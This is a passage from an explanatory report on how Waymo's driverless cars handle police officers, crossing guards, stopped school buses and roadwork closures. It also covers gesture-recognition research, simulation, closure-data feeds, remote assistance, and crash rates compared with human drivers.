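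Leigh Henderson, a parent at the school, blamed the street, which she said needed more paint and signs, and said human drivers went the wrong way "day after day after day". That is a fair defence of driving the wrong way, but it does less to excuse the response to the police officer, because a driver who has misread a sign will usually stop when an officer steps in.

Police said another Waymo had gone the wrong way there two days earlier. They told the company about the daily traffic changes, and the school district said they had also discussed geofencing, which would keep the cars off nearby streets during drop-off and pick-up. Waymo said it had "made adjustments to our operations". If the adjustment was a geofence, it should prevent a third wrong-way drive on Townsend Avenue, but it won't make the cars better at obeying officers elsewhere.

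Austin police consider this a problem with driverless cars in general, not only Waymo's. Lieutenant William White told the city council that the cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers", The Austin Chronicle reported. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counts 172 complaints about Waymo, but these date only from July 2024.

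White describes a car that ranks the green light above the officer, but the description could equally fit a car that never understood the gesture and fell back on the light. The city's public log doesn't help much because the 248 entries it had for all companies mix ignored police directions with collisions, near misses and stalled cars, and officials do not verify them independently.

Waymo's recall filing is better evidence that the problem extends beyond the incidents in a few videos. The company filed the recall on 19 November 2026 over how its cars respond to people directing traffic at intersections. Under federal law, a company files such a recall when it decides that a defect affects safety.

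### Police on the freeway

On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, near San Francisco, slowing and holding traffic behind patrol cars while someone cleared debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates, before a patrol car swerves into the gap. The Waymo then stayed behind with the rest of the traffic.

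The patrol said that the car "ultimately complied", according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. That description is generous, because any car that avoids collisions will stop when a police cruiser blocks its way. The car's hesitation is harder to interpret, because the software may have partly recognised the traffic break or may only have detected that the gap was too narrow.

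In this incident, the car had to recognize from the patrol cars holding back traffic, rather than from a hand signal, that the open road beyond them was temporarily closed. The coned-off lanes, which California's DMV also cited in its freeway order, posed the same difficulty. After the order, Riggs said of the cars that "many times, it can't understand context", a remark repeated in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*.

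Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone in May 2026, said that officers in the patrol car behind shouted "Stop Waymo" at it, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. The car drove on. In late 2025, a Waymo in Los Angeles drove through a police standoff while officers had their guns drawn, FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reported. Neither outlet mentions an officer signalling to that car, so it may have failed to recognise a scene that most drivers would have avoided, rather than disobeyed an instruction.

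Sometimes officers stop signaling and drive the car themselves. After a fire on I-280 in August 2025, a highway-patrol officer telephoned Waymo, got permission to drive the car, and took it the wrong way off the freeway, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Driving the wrong way on a freeway is safe and lawful only when the police have closed the road and directed traffic that way, so this is about the hardest override for a planner to handle. In March 2026, an Austin officer also had to move a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

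Robotaxis also handle some of these encounters successfully, though people seldom film them. *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* describes a Waymo that encountered police at a blocked lane. The passenger said it "figured out it needed to turn around" only when it reached a second officer. Waymo said the car had pulled aside as the police wanted, then turned around and left the lane within 90 seconds. Both accounts can be true. A 90-second delay matters little at a quiet road closure, but it would be serious if an ambulance were stuck behind the car.

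### The child in Santa Monica

In the most serious recent collision near a crossing guard, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a girl on 23 January 2026 when she ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, a crossing guard and other children were in the area. The collision may have had nothing to do with obeying the guard, since no public account describes the guard signalling to the car.

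Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driving. But the comparison is with a human in the same situation, presumably driving at the same speed, so it doesn't show whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, a car travels about 8 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, whereas a car going 10 mph would stop in about 4 metres.

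NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones at drop-off and pick-up times. A crossing guard there is useful to the software even when she isn't signalling, because her presence means that children are nearby. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs said that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. But a careful driver who notices a guard, several children and a double-parked SUV will often drive below the limit.

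### When the vest is the problem

Reflective strips help human drivers see guards and road workers at night, but they can prevent some automatic braking systems from working. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, published a test of three cars in January 2025. Each drove at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road, in darkness or under one of two levels of street lighting.

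Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. That run combined reflective strips with the dimmer street lighting, and the car still shed more than 80% of its speed, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*.

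The Forester's results show that a car can detect a person wearing the strips. The other two cars probably did worse because the strips reflect so much headlight into the camera that the software detects a few bright bars and no human outline. Better processing or more training pictures might fix this. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), David Harkey, the institute's president, called it "untenable" that safety clothing might hide people from the technology.

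All three are driver-assistance systems, so the test is not evidence about robotaxis. Lidar would add a second way to detect the dummy. Reflective material can return a lidar pulse so strong that it smears into neighbouring points, but a car still has reason to brake for a smeared object in the road. The test matters more for flaggers on night shifts than for school crossing guards, who work mostly in daylight. The institute wants more research on the clothing that road crews and emergency workers wear.

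### Teaching software to read gestures

Early work on traffic gestures mostly left out the car's view of the street. The Traffic Control Gesture dataset, which Wiederer and colleagues introduced in 2020, contains 250 sequences of moving three-dimensional skeletons without any video. Researchers can use it to study arm movements, but not to test whether software can find an officer in a crowd. Chinese researchers have built a similar dataset of the eight standard signals that China's traffic police use.

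Networks trained on a fixed set of signals can do well. Tandon and colleagues cite one that recognised traffic controllers' gestures nearly 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to do so. A car at 25 mph travels 7 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the officer is 30 metres away. But that result came from controlled conditions, and nobody knows how well such networks work in smoke or bad weather, or when a fire engine half hides the officer.

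Guards and officers also improvise. Vision-language models are appealing because they might correctly interpret gestures they weren't trained on. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three of these models in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*. They filmed one actor in front of a white wall in eight clips of one to four seconds, then cut the clips into 62 pieces of eight frames. They asked each model to choose from nine options, such as "stop", "reverse" or "hail". For comparison, they scored descriptions written by licensed drivers.

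| Source of the answer, per Bossen and colleagues | Accuracy | F1 | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 0.72 | 0.70 | Good on "left", "reverse" and "stop" |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | Took "reverse" for "stop" and "left" for "forward" |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | "Stop" 56 times out of 62 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | "Hail" 53 times out of 62 |

Qwen2 would probably have scored about as well by answering "stop" every time. In a car, that would at least be cautious. VideoLLaMA2's tendency to mistake an officer's signal for a passenger hailing a cab is worse, because a robotaxi might pull over next to the officer.

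The human score of 0.72 is low for people who had seen the whole clip and knew its title. At 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, which is often too short to contain a gesture. Longer footage did not help the models much, however. When Bossen and colleagues gave them the whole "reverse" clip, VideoLLaMA2's answer was still "stop", and VideoLLaMA3's was still only that the man was making a gesture with his hands.

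The team also asked the models to describe the gestures in their own words and compared the wording with a reference description. The models averaged 0.44 to 0.50 on a similarity scale, but the licensed drivers scored only 0.54, so this measure hardly separates good descriptions from bad ones. An informal trial produced false alarms, such as ChatGPT reporting that a small girl was raising an arm to wave or point when her arms were at her sides.

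These results are little guide to what a robotaxi company could build today, because the models were small enough to run on one graphics card, had no training on traffic gestures, and are now more than a year old. But the test was easier than a real street in one respect, since the actor stood only 1 or 2 metres from the camera with nobody else in view. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) repeats the warning that models relying on vision alone are not yet reliable enough, but it uses the same two collections of clips, so it is not independent confirmation. It proposes adding microphones. These could pick up a guard's whistle and alert the car that somebody is signalling, but the whistle would not show which car she wants to stop.

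Commercial fleets may be well ahead of this research. Tandon and colleagues cite an independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD that found some robotaxis respond to traffic police. The companies do not publish how often their cars respond correctly.

### How sure the car has to be

Tandon and colleagues suggest that perception should give the planner two levels of confidence, one in its reading of the gesture and one in the person's authority to give it. The planner would then have to decide how much confidence is enough. Let q be the probability that a real order applies to the car, B the cost of ignoring a real order, and C the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice when

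q × B > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (B + C)

If someone holds up a hand while the light is green, stopping unnecessarily delays the car by a few seconds, but driving on could kill a child. With C set at 1 for the first mistake and B at 100 for the second, the car should stop if it is even 1% sure that it is being told to. If someone waves the car through a red light, going by mistake could cause a crash, while waiting by mistake only holds up traffic. The two values therefore swap, and the car should be 99% sure of the signal before it moves. These numbers are invented, and a real car could not stop for every raised hand in a busy city, but in both cases one mistake is much more harmful than the other.

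A cautious planner could therefore stop reliably for crossing guards and still infuriate police officers by not moving when they try to wave it through a red light. That would explain part of what White described in Austin. It can't explain the Waymo in Alamo Heights, because the officer there was trying to keep the car out of a street full of children, and stopping would have had almost no downside.

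## Whether more data, simulation, closure notices and remote staff repair the failures

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign when it stops to let children on or off. The sign serves the same purpose as a crossing guard's raised paddle, but it should be easier for a driverless car to obey because it looks much the same on every bus and involves no gestures. Waymo's cars still drove past stopped school buses more than 30 times in Austin and Atlanta. Cameras on every Austin school bus kept recording while Waymo tried to fix the fault, which makes this an unusually good test of whether repairs work.

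### The school buses of Austin

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted a federal investigation. A driverless Waymo approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. It had clearly detected the bus, because it steered around it. NHTSA opened the investigation that October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

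Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by 20 November it had counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars since classes began in August. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, and some did not stop at all. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

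Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and prompt it to move. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but its planner then put keeping out of the way above obeying the stop arm. More pictures of school buses would not have corrected that ranking. Waymo changed it, made other improvements it did not describe, and installed the new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

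This explanation covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, the earliest on 25 September, but its cars had received 20 in Austin alone by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars on video never visibly slowed. The November update may well have fixed the fault that Waymo found but left others in place.

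Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district counted five violations in the two weeks after 5 November. Waymo was still installing the software for most of that time, so some of those cars may not have had it, but the violation on 1 December happened after installation was finished. The December recall added no new software. It formally recorded the update that Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier, although Koopman treats it as a second failed repair.

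### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. The company called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). From that wording, Waymo seems to have suspected that its cars were misreading the buses' lights, in addition to the ranking error. If so, the session was the kind of targeted data collection used to fix failures caused by missing data.

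The district's cameras recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Hafezizadeh said two or three came after the session. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but didn't stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

The December violations came too soon to show whether the new recordings helped. Cummings, who doubts that more data can make the cars reliable, has pointed out that retraining takes weeks or months. The cars were therefore probably still running networks that Waymo had not trained on those recordings. Cummings has also pointed out that data from a car park may not transfer to the street.

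Her second point is partly about repetition. If each car recorded ten frames a second, the session produced 288,000 frames, but they all showed the same seven buses in one place. When n frames fall into groups of m, and frames in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With seven groups of about 41,000 frames and a modest ρ of 0.1, the whole session is worth about 70. A car park also lacks the traffic, parked vans and running children that surround a bus on a school morning.

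The session also could not have proved that the cars were fixed. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company's cars safely navigated thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If the cars failed at one bus in 1,000, a hundred staged passes would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one failure.

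The 2026 record is a fairer test, but it is mixed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that on 25 March, more than three months after the session, a Waymo passed another Austin bus that was loading children. Waymo said in November that it had received no citations since March, a period of about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. In December and early January, its cars had received roughly one Austin citation per school week, and at that rate 20 weeks without one would be almost impossible by chance. If Waymo's claim is right, something improved. The cause could have been a retrained network, another change to the rules, better instructions for remote staff, or routes that avoid bus stops, but Waymo has not disclosed which.

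NHTSA is now examining whether the 2025 repair was adequate. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. That finding alone doesn't show that the repair failed, because there was far more time after the update than before it. For example, if there were 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 40 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

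Koopman thinks people are easier to correct than self-driving cars. He cites the school district's police, who told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Koopman's own rough estimate is that only about 1% of human drivers had received a citation at all. Cited drivers were therefore no less likely to get a second citation than drivers in general were to get a first.

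### Practice in generated scenes

A fleet can easily record common sights such as school buses, but it may take years to record a rare one such as a lion. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it could generate rare scenes with the Waymo World Model, a neural network that produces simulated camera images and lidar readings together. The model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further so that it could use what it had learned from flat video to produce three-dimensional lidar points like those from Waymo's own sensors.

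In outline, such a model works one instant at a time. If o stands for the sensor readings, a for the car's latest action and c for the engineers' instructions, it draws the next set of readings from

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ, c)

Suppose an engineer takes a recorded drive and asks the model in plain words to add a Texas longhorn to the road. The model generates the images and laser points that the car's sensors might have recorded. Waymo's driving software processes them as if they were real and brakes. The model then generates the view from the slower car, and the loop repeats until the car has stopped or hit the animal.

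Engineers can also rearrange the lanes, the traffic lights and the other road users, or send the car down a path it didn't originally take. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive fail if the car strays too far from its original path, because no camera recorded the view from there. The World Model fills in the missing view. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar, and change a scene's weather from sunny to cloudy. Waymo could therefore test its driving software on the same street with and without an overcast sky, but it has not published such a comparison.

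Waymo's simulated examples include an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. An elephant is an easy case because it is large and solid, and a car that detects only that something is in the road will stop for it. The simulation can accurately show whether a kitten 50 metres away returns two laser points, six or none only if the model has learned well how lidar behaves on small, furry objects, and Waymo's recordings may contain few of those. The simulation is therefore likely to be least accurate in the cases where the car most needs training.

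Context is even harder to generate. The model can draw a flagger waving traffic through, but somebody has to specify what the car should do in response. Engineers won't ask for a closure they haven't thought of, although random changes to the layout may produce it by chance.

Waymo says that simulation lets its software master difficult situations long before it meets them on the road. Its announcement includes no figure for how much practice in the World Model changed the number of errors in real traffic. The CARLA experiments on roadworks and cloud are a reason for caution, because their results did not always hold in new towns or on real photographs. Waymo's generated scenes look much more realistic than CARLA's, but looking real to people does not guarantee that the driving software will respond to them as it would on the street.

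Waymo could test both its simulator and a software repair by replaying real failures. If the old software drives into a simulated copy of a lane closure that it entered on the road, and the new software doesn't, that is some evidence that both the simulator and the repair work. Results from the road would be stronger evidence, but measuring an improvement there takes many failures. Waymo would need about 47 failures before a repair and 24 over the same mileage afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual statistical threshold, that the repair had halved the error rate. Its cars have had at least 17 known collisions with animals in about five years, so confirming even a large reduction in those collisions would take years.

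### Telling the cars where the closures are

Road authorities approve most lane closures and record the dates in a database days or weeks before anyone puts out a cone. The Phoenix closures that Waymo's cars entered in April were planned this way. It makes little sense for each car, travelling at 65 mph, to work out from a few cones and a sign that a lane is closed when the transport department already knows.

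Even an unreliable closure notice can help a car interpret a scene it only partly recognises. Suppose one stretch of freeway in 1,000 has a closed lane, and the cameras provide enough evidence to raise the probability of a closure from 0.1% to 30%. That may be too low to keep the car out of the lane. If a published notice lists a closure there, and such notices are right half the time, the same camera evidence raises the probability from 50% to 99.8%. A notice also gives the route planner time to send the car another way, so the car may never have to interpret the cones.

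Human drivers benefit too, since navigation apps can use the same notices. But the United States has thousands of road authorities, and if each describes its closures differently, every company has to write software for each one. To solve this, the US Department of Transportation worked with road agencies and companies on a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). An authority publishes a file at a fixed web address, and other people's software downloads it at regular intervals. Each entry in the file describes one stretch of affected road. The values below are invented.

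| Part of a WZDx entry | Example | Use to a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A line of map coordinates along the northbound lanes | Matches the closure to the stored map |
| Start and end time | 9 pm to 5 am | Shows when the stored map will be wrong |
| Lanes, numbered from the left | 1 closed, 2 and 3 open | Shows which lane to avoid |
| Speed limit | Reduced to 55 mph | Slows the car before the first cone |
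| Workers | Present | Raises the penalty for entering |
| Verification | Start time confirmed, start position not | Shows how far to trust the entry |

The verification fields matter because crews do not keep exactly to the schedule. They may start early because traffic is light, finish late because a machine broke down, or cancel the job because of rain without removing the entry. The published position can also be wrong. If the first cone stands 200 metres before the published start, a car at 65 mph reaches it about seven seconds sooner than expected. A small sideways error can put a closure on the wrong carriageway, or on the freeway instead of the ramp beside it.

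Some closures never appear in a feed, because a small town doesn't have one or a contractor forgot to enter the job. Nobody can publish an unplanned closure in advance. The highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280 in November 2026 was for debris, and it would have ended before most offices could have entered it.

Missing entries are dangerous if a company's software treats the lack of a notice as evidence that a road is open. Suppose the feed lists 80% of closures. When it lists none, a planner that applies the arithmetic literally should cut the odds of a closure to a fifth of their previous value, so a 30% estimate based on camera evidence would fall to 8%. The car would handle published closures better but all the others worse. A safer rule is to let a notice raise the estimated chance of a closure but never let the absence of one lower it.

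Equipment that reports its own position would help with late and misplaced entries. WZDx has a separate feed for devices such as arrow boards, which can transmit where they are and which way they are pointing traffic. Crews already have to switch on the arrow board, so this adds no paperwork, but somebody has to buy the connected equipment. The best argument for using public money is that the same data warn human drivers, who also crash into roadworks. Taxpayers may reasonably question paying to make up for a private company's weak perception software.

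Advance notice could cover school buses as well as roadworks. Koopman points out that Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, and that districts publish their bus stops with estimated times. A car with this data could prepare for flashing lights at the next corner when a bus is due there, before its cameras detect any.

### Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is meant for situations that closure notices don't cover. When the software can't choose between two readings of a scene, the car slows or stops and sends a question to a remote staff member.

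The US National Transportation Safety Board described one such exchange in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January, on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

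The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car drove past. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the bus's arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but none crashed.

The software did well up to the last step, stopping the car when human drivers did not and sending the agent the right question. But it should hardly have needed help on a clear morning, which suggests that recognising active signals was still a problem a month after the car-park session. The violation is also a poor test of that session's data, because the car might have remained stopped if the agent had answered correctly.

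Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or explained publicly why the agent answered "No". Passing traffic may have made the bus appear not to be loading, or the agent's picture may have been poor. Either way, Waymo had let one person's answer release a car when waiting would have done almost no harm. It could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a school bus, but two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. Both would therefore be wrong more often than the one case in 2,500 expected if each erred independently 2% of the time. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the car stopped as long as its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the agent answers.

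Remote staff can't help with a scene if the car never sends them a request. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 odd scenes and its software would mishandle 100 of them. The software has low confidence in 60 of those 100 and sends them to the staff, who answer 95% of requests correctly. The staff prevent 57 failures and miss three, while the other 40 cars fail without requesting help. If the software also sends 200 scenes that it would have handled correctly, the staff's errors add ten failures. The total is then 53 instead of 100, and it would be 40 if the staff made no errors.

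A car that mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one is one of those 40. Engineers can program the software to request help from remote staff more often, but on a freeway the answer may come too late. At 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, which is longer than the taper that closes a lane. The car would have to slow sharply or stop while it waited, which would create a new hazard for the traffic behind.

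Remote staff are more useful once the car has stopped and people know that something is wrong. After the collision with the child in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent had a clear task and enough time to do it properly.

### Keeping the cars away

When a company can't yet repair a failure, it can narrow the operating limits to keep its cars away from the scene. On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to, but Waymo refused to stop.

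The request was burdensome because it covered a third of the day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests narrower limits. The cars could avoid scheduled bus stops around the published times, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children, whatever its lights show. The first limit could fail when buses run late, and the second might leave a car waiting behind an empty bus. But a delay of a few minutes is worth accepting if the car no longer has to read the bus's signals.

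Restrictions work best when the car can follow them without recognising anything difficult. It can avoid school hours with only a clock and freeways with only a map. A rule against driving through roadworks still requires the car to recognise them, which is what it failed to do. Floods fall in between, because forecasts usually predict heavy rain but not the depth of water in a particular street. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars entered flooded streets, CBS News reported. The pause kept the cars out of the water but did not change how they would respond to it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company described cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop.

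Avoiding one kind of scene can also expose the cars to others. A Waymo barred from US 101 has to take city streets, where there are more pedestrians, dogs and school crossings. When a restriction ends, the car still has the same weaknesses unless the company has fixed them. Waymo restricted its freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, resumed it with new software, and was restricting it again by November.

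A fleet that avoids closures collects no new examples of them. Waymo can still collect examples in its continuing freeway tests, because the specialists behind the wheel can take over before a car enters a closed lane. The tests could also supply some of the evidence California wants before it lifts the ban, if Waymo counts both the closures the cars meet and those where a specialist has to take over.

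## How much harm these failures do, compared with human drivers

A driverless car can make mistakes that no competent driver would make and still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It calculates that crashes causing any injury were 82% lower, as were crashes that set off an airbag.

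Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes where Waymo's cars had about three. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the count is small. A 95% interval around three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This probably raises the human crash rate, because Waymo's passengers mostly travel in dense areas, where people crash more often, but it is a fairer comparison than a citywide average.

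National averages are also a poor yardstick because they count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, which counts a collision between two cars once, although both cars' miles are in the denominator. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. Waymo calculates that the equivalent human figure for 2022 is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

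People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate by nearly half to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so if some of those also go unreported, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

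The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because it has only annual figures for human mileage.

The comparison leaves out freeway driving, for both the company's cars and human drivers, because the company's cars have driven too few miles on freeways. The freeway lane closures that its cars entered in 2026 therefore could not have affected the comparison, even if someone had been hurt.

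Kusano and colleagues published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with results for the first 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers have therefore checked the method and those early results, but not the updated figures on Waymo's website. Waymo publishes the data behind those figures, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The company also sorts its injury crashes into types, including these five:

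| Type of injury crash, per Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The pedestrian figures are the most relevant to school crossings, and they make it unlikely that these cars are generally dangerous to people on foot. But Waymo has no separate category for roadworks, animals or people directing traffic, so the table doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers in any of those scenes.

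### What outside researchers found

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

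Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for descriptions of each crash. It could not calculate rates for other companies because they did not publish their driverless miles.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Like the study of crashes at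 dawn and dusk, this comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Jang measured how often a crash caused an injury, not how often cars crashed, so this doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. Waymo also points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

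Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined who caused 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, using Waymo's accounts of them. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Nearly all of Waymo's own mistakes were cases of being too cautious. Waymo wrote the accounts, so they warrant some doubt, but it would be hard to disguise who hit whom in a rear-end collision.

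### Harm that a crash rate leaves out

One of the most dramatic crashes in that review would not count in Waymo's comparison. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but then an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

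Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway. It would apparently have excluded the same crash on a city street, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Waymo has a sound reason for that rule, since police records don't count untouched vehicles for human drivers either. But cars that stop in strange places are likely to cause this kind of crash more often than human drivers do, and the comparison doesn't measure that difference.

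Injury rates also exclude near misses, such as the close calls that San Francisco crossing guards described in 2024, and errors that injure no one, such as driving through an empty construction zone. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed, according to SFist.

Crash rates also don't measure the harm caused by delay. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. When they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). A delay like that ruins the evening for most people, but it could be fatal for someone waiting for an ambulance, and the death would probably not appear in any record of robotaxi crashes.

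### Hundreds of incidents, with no denominator

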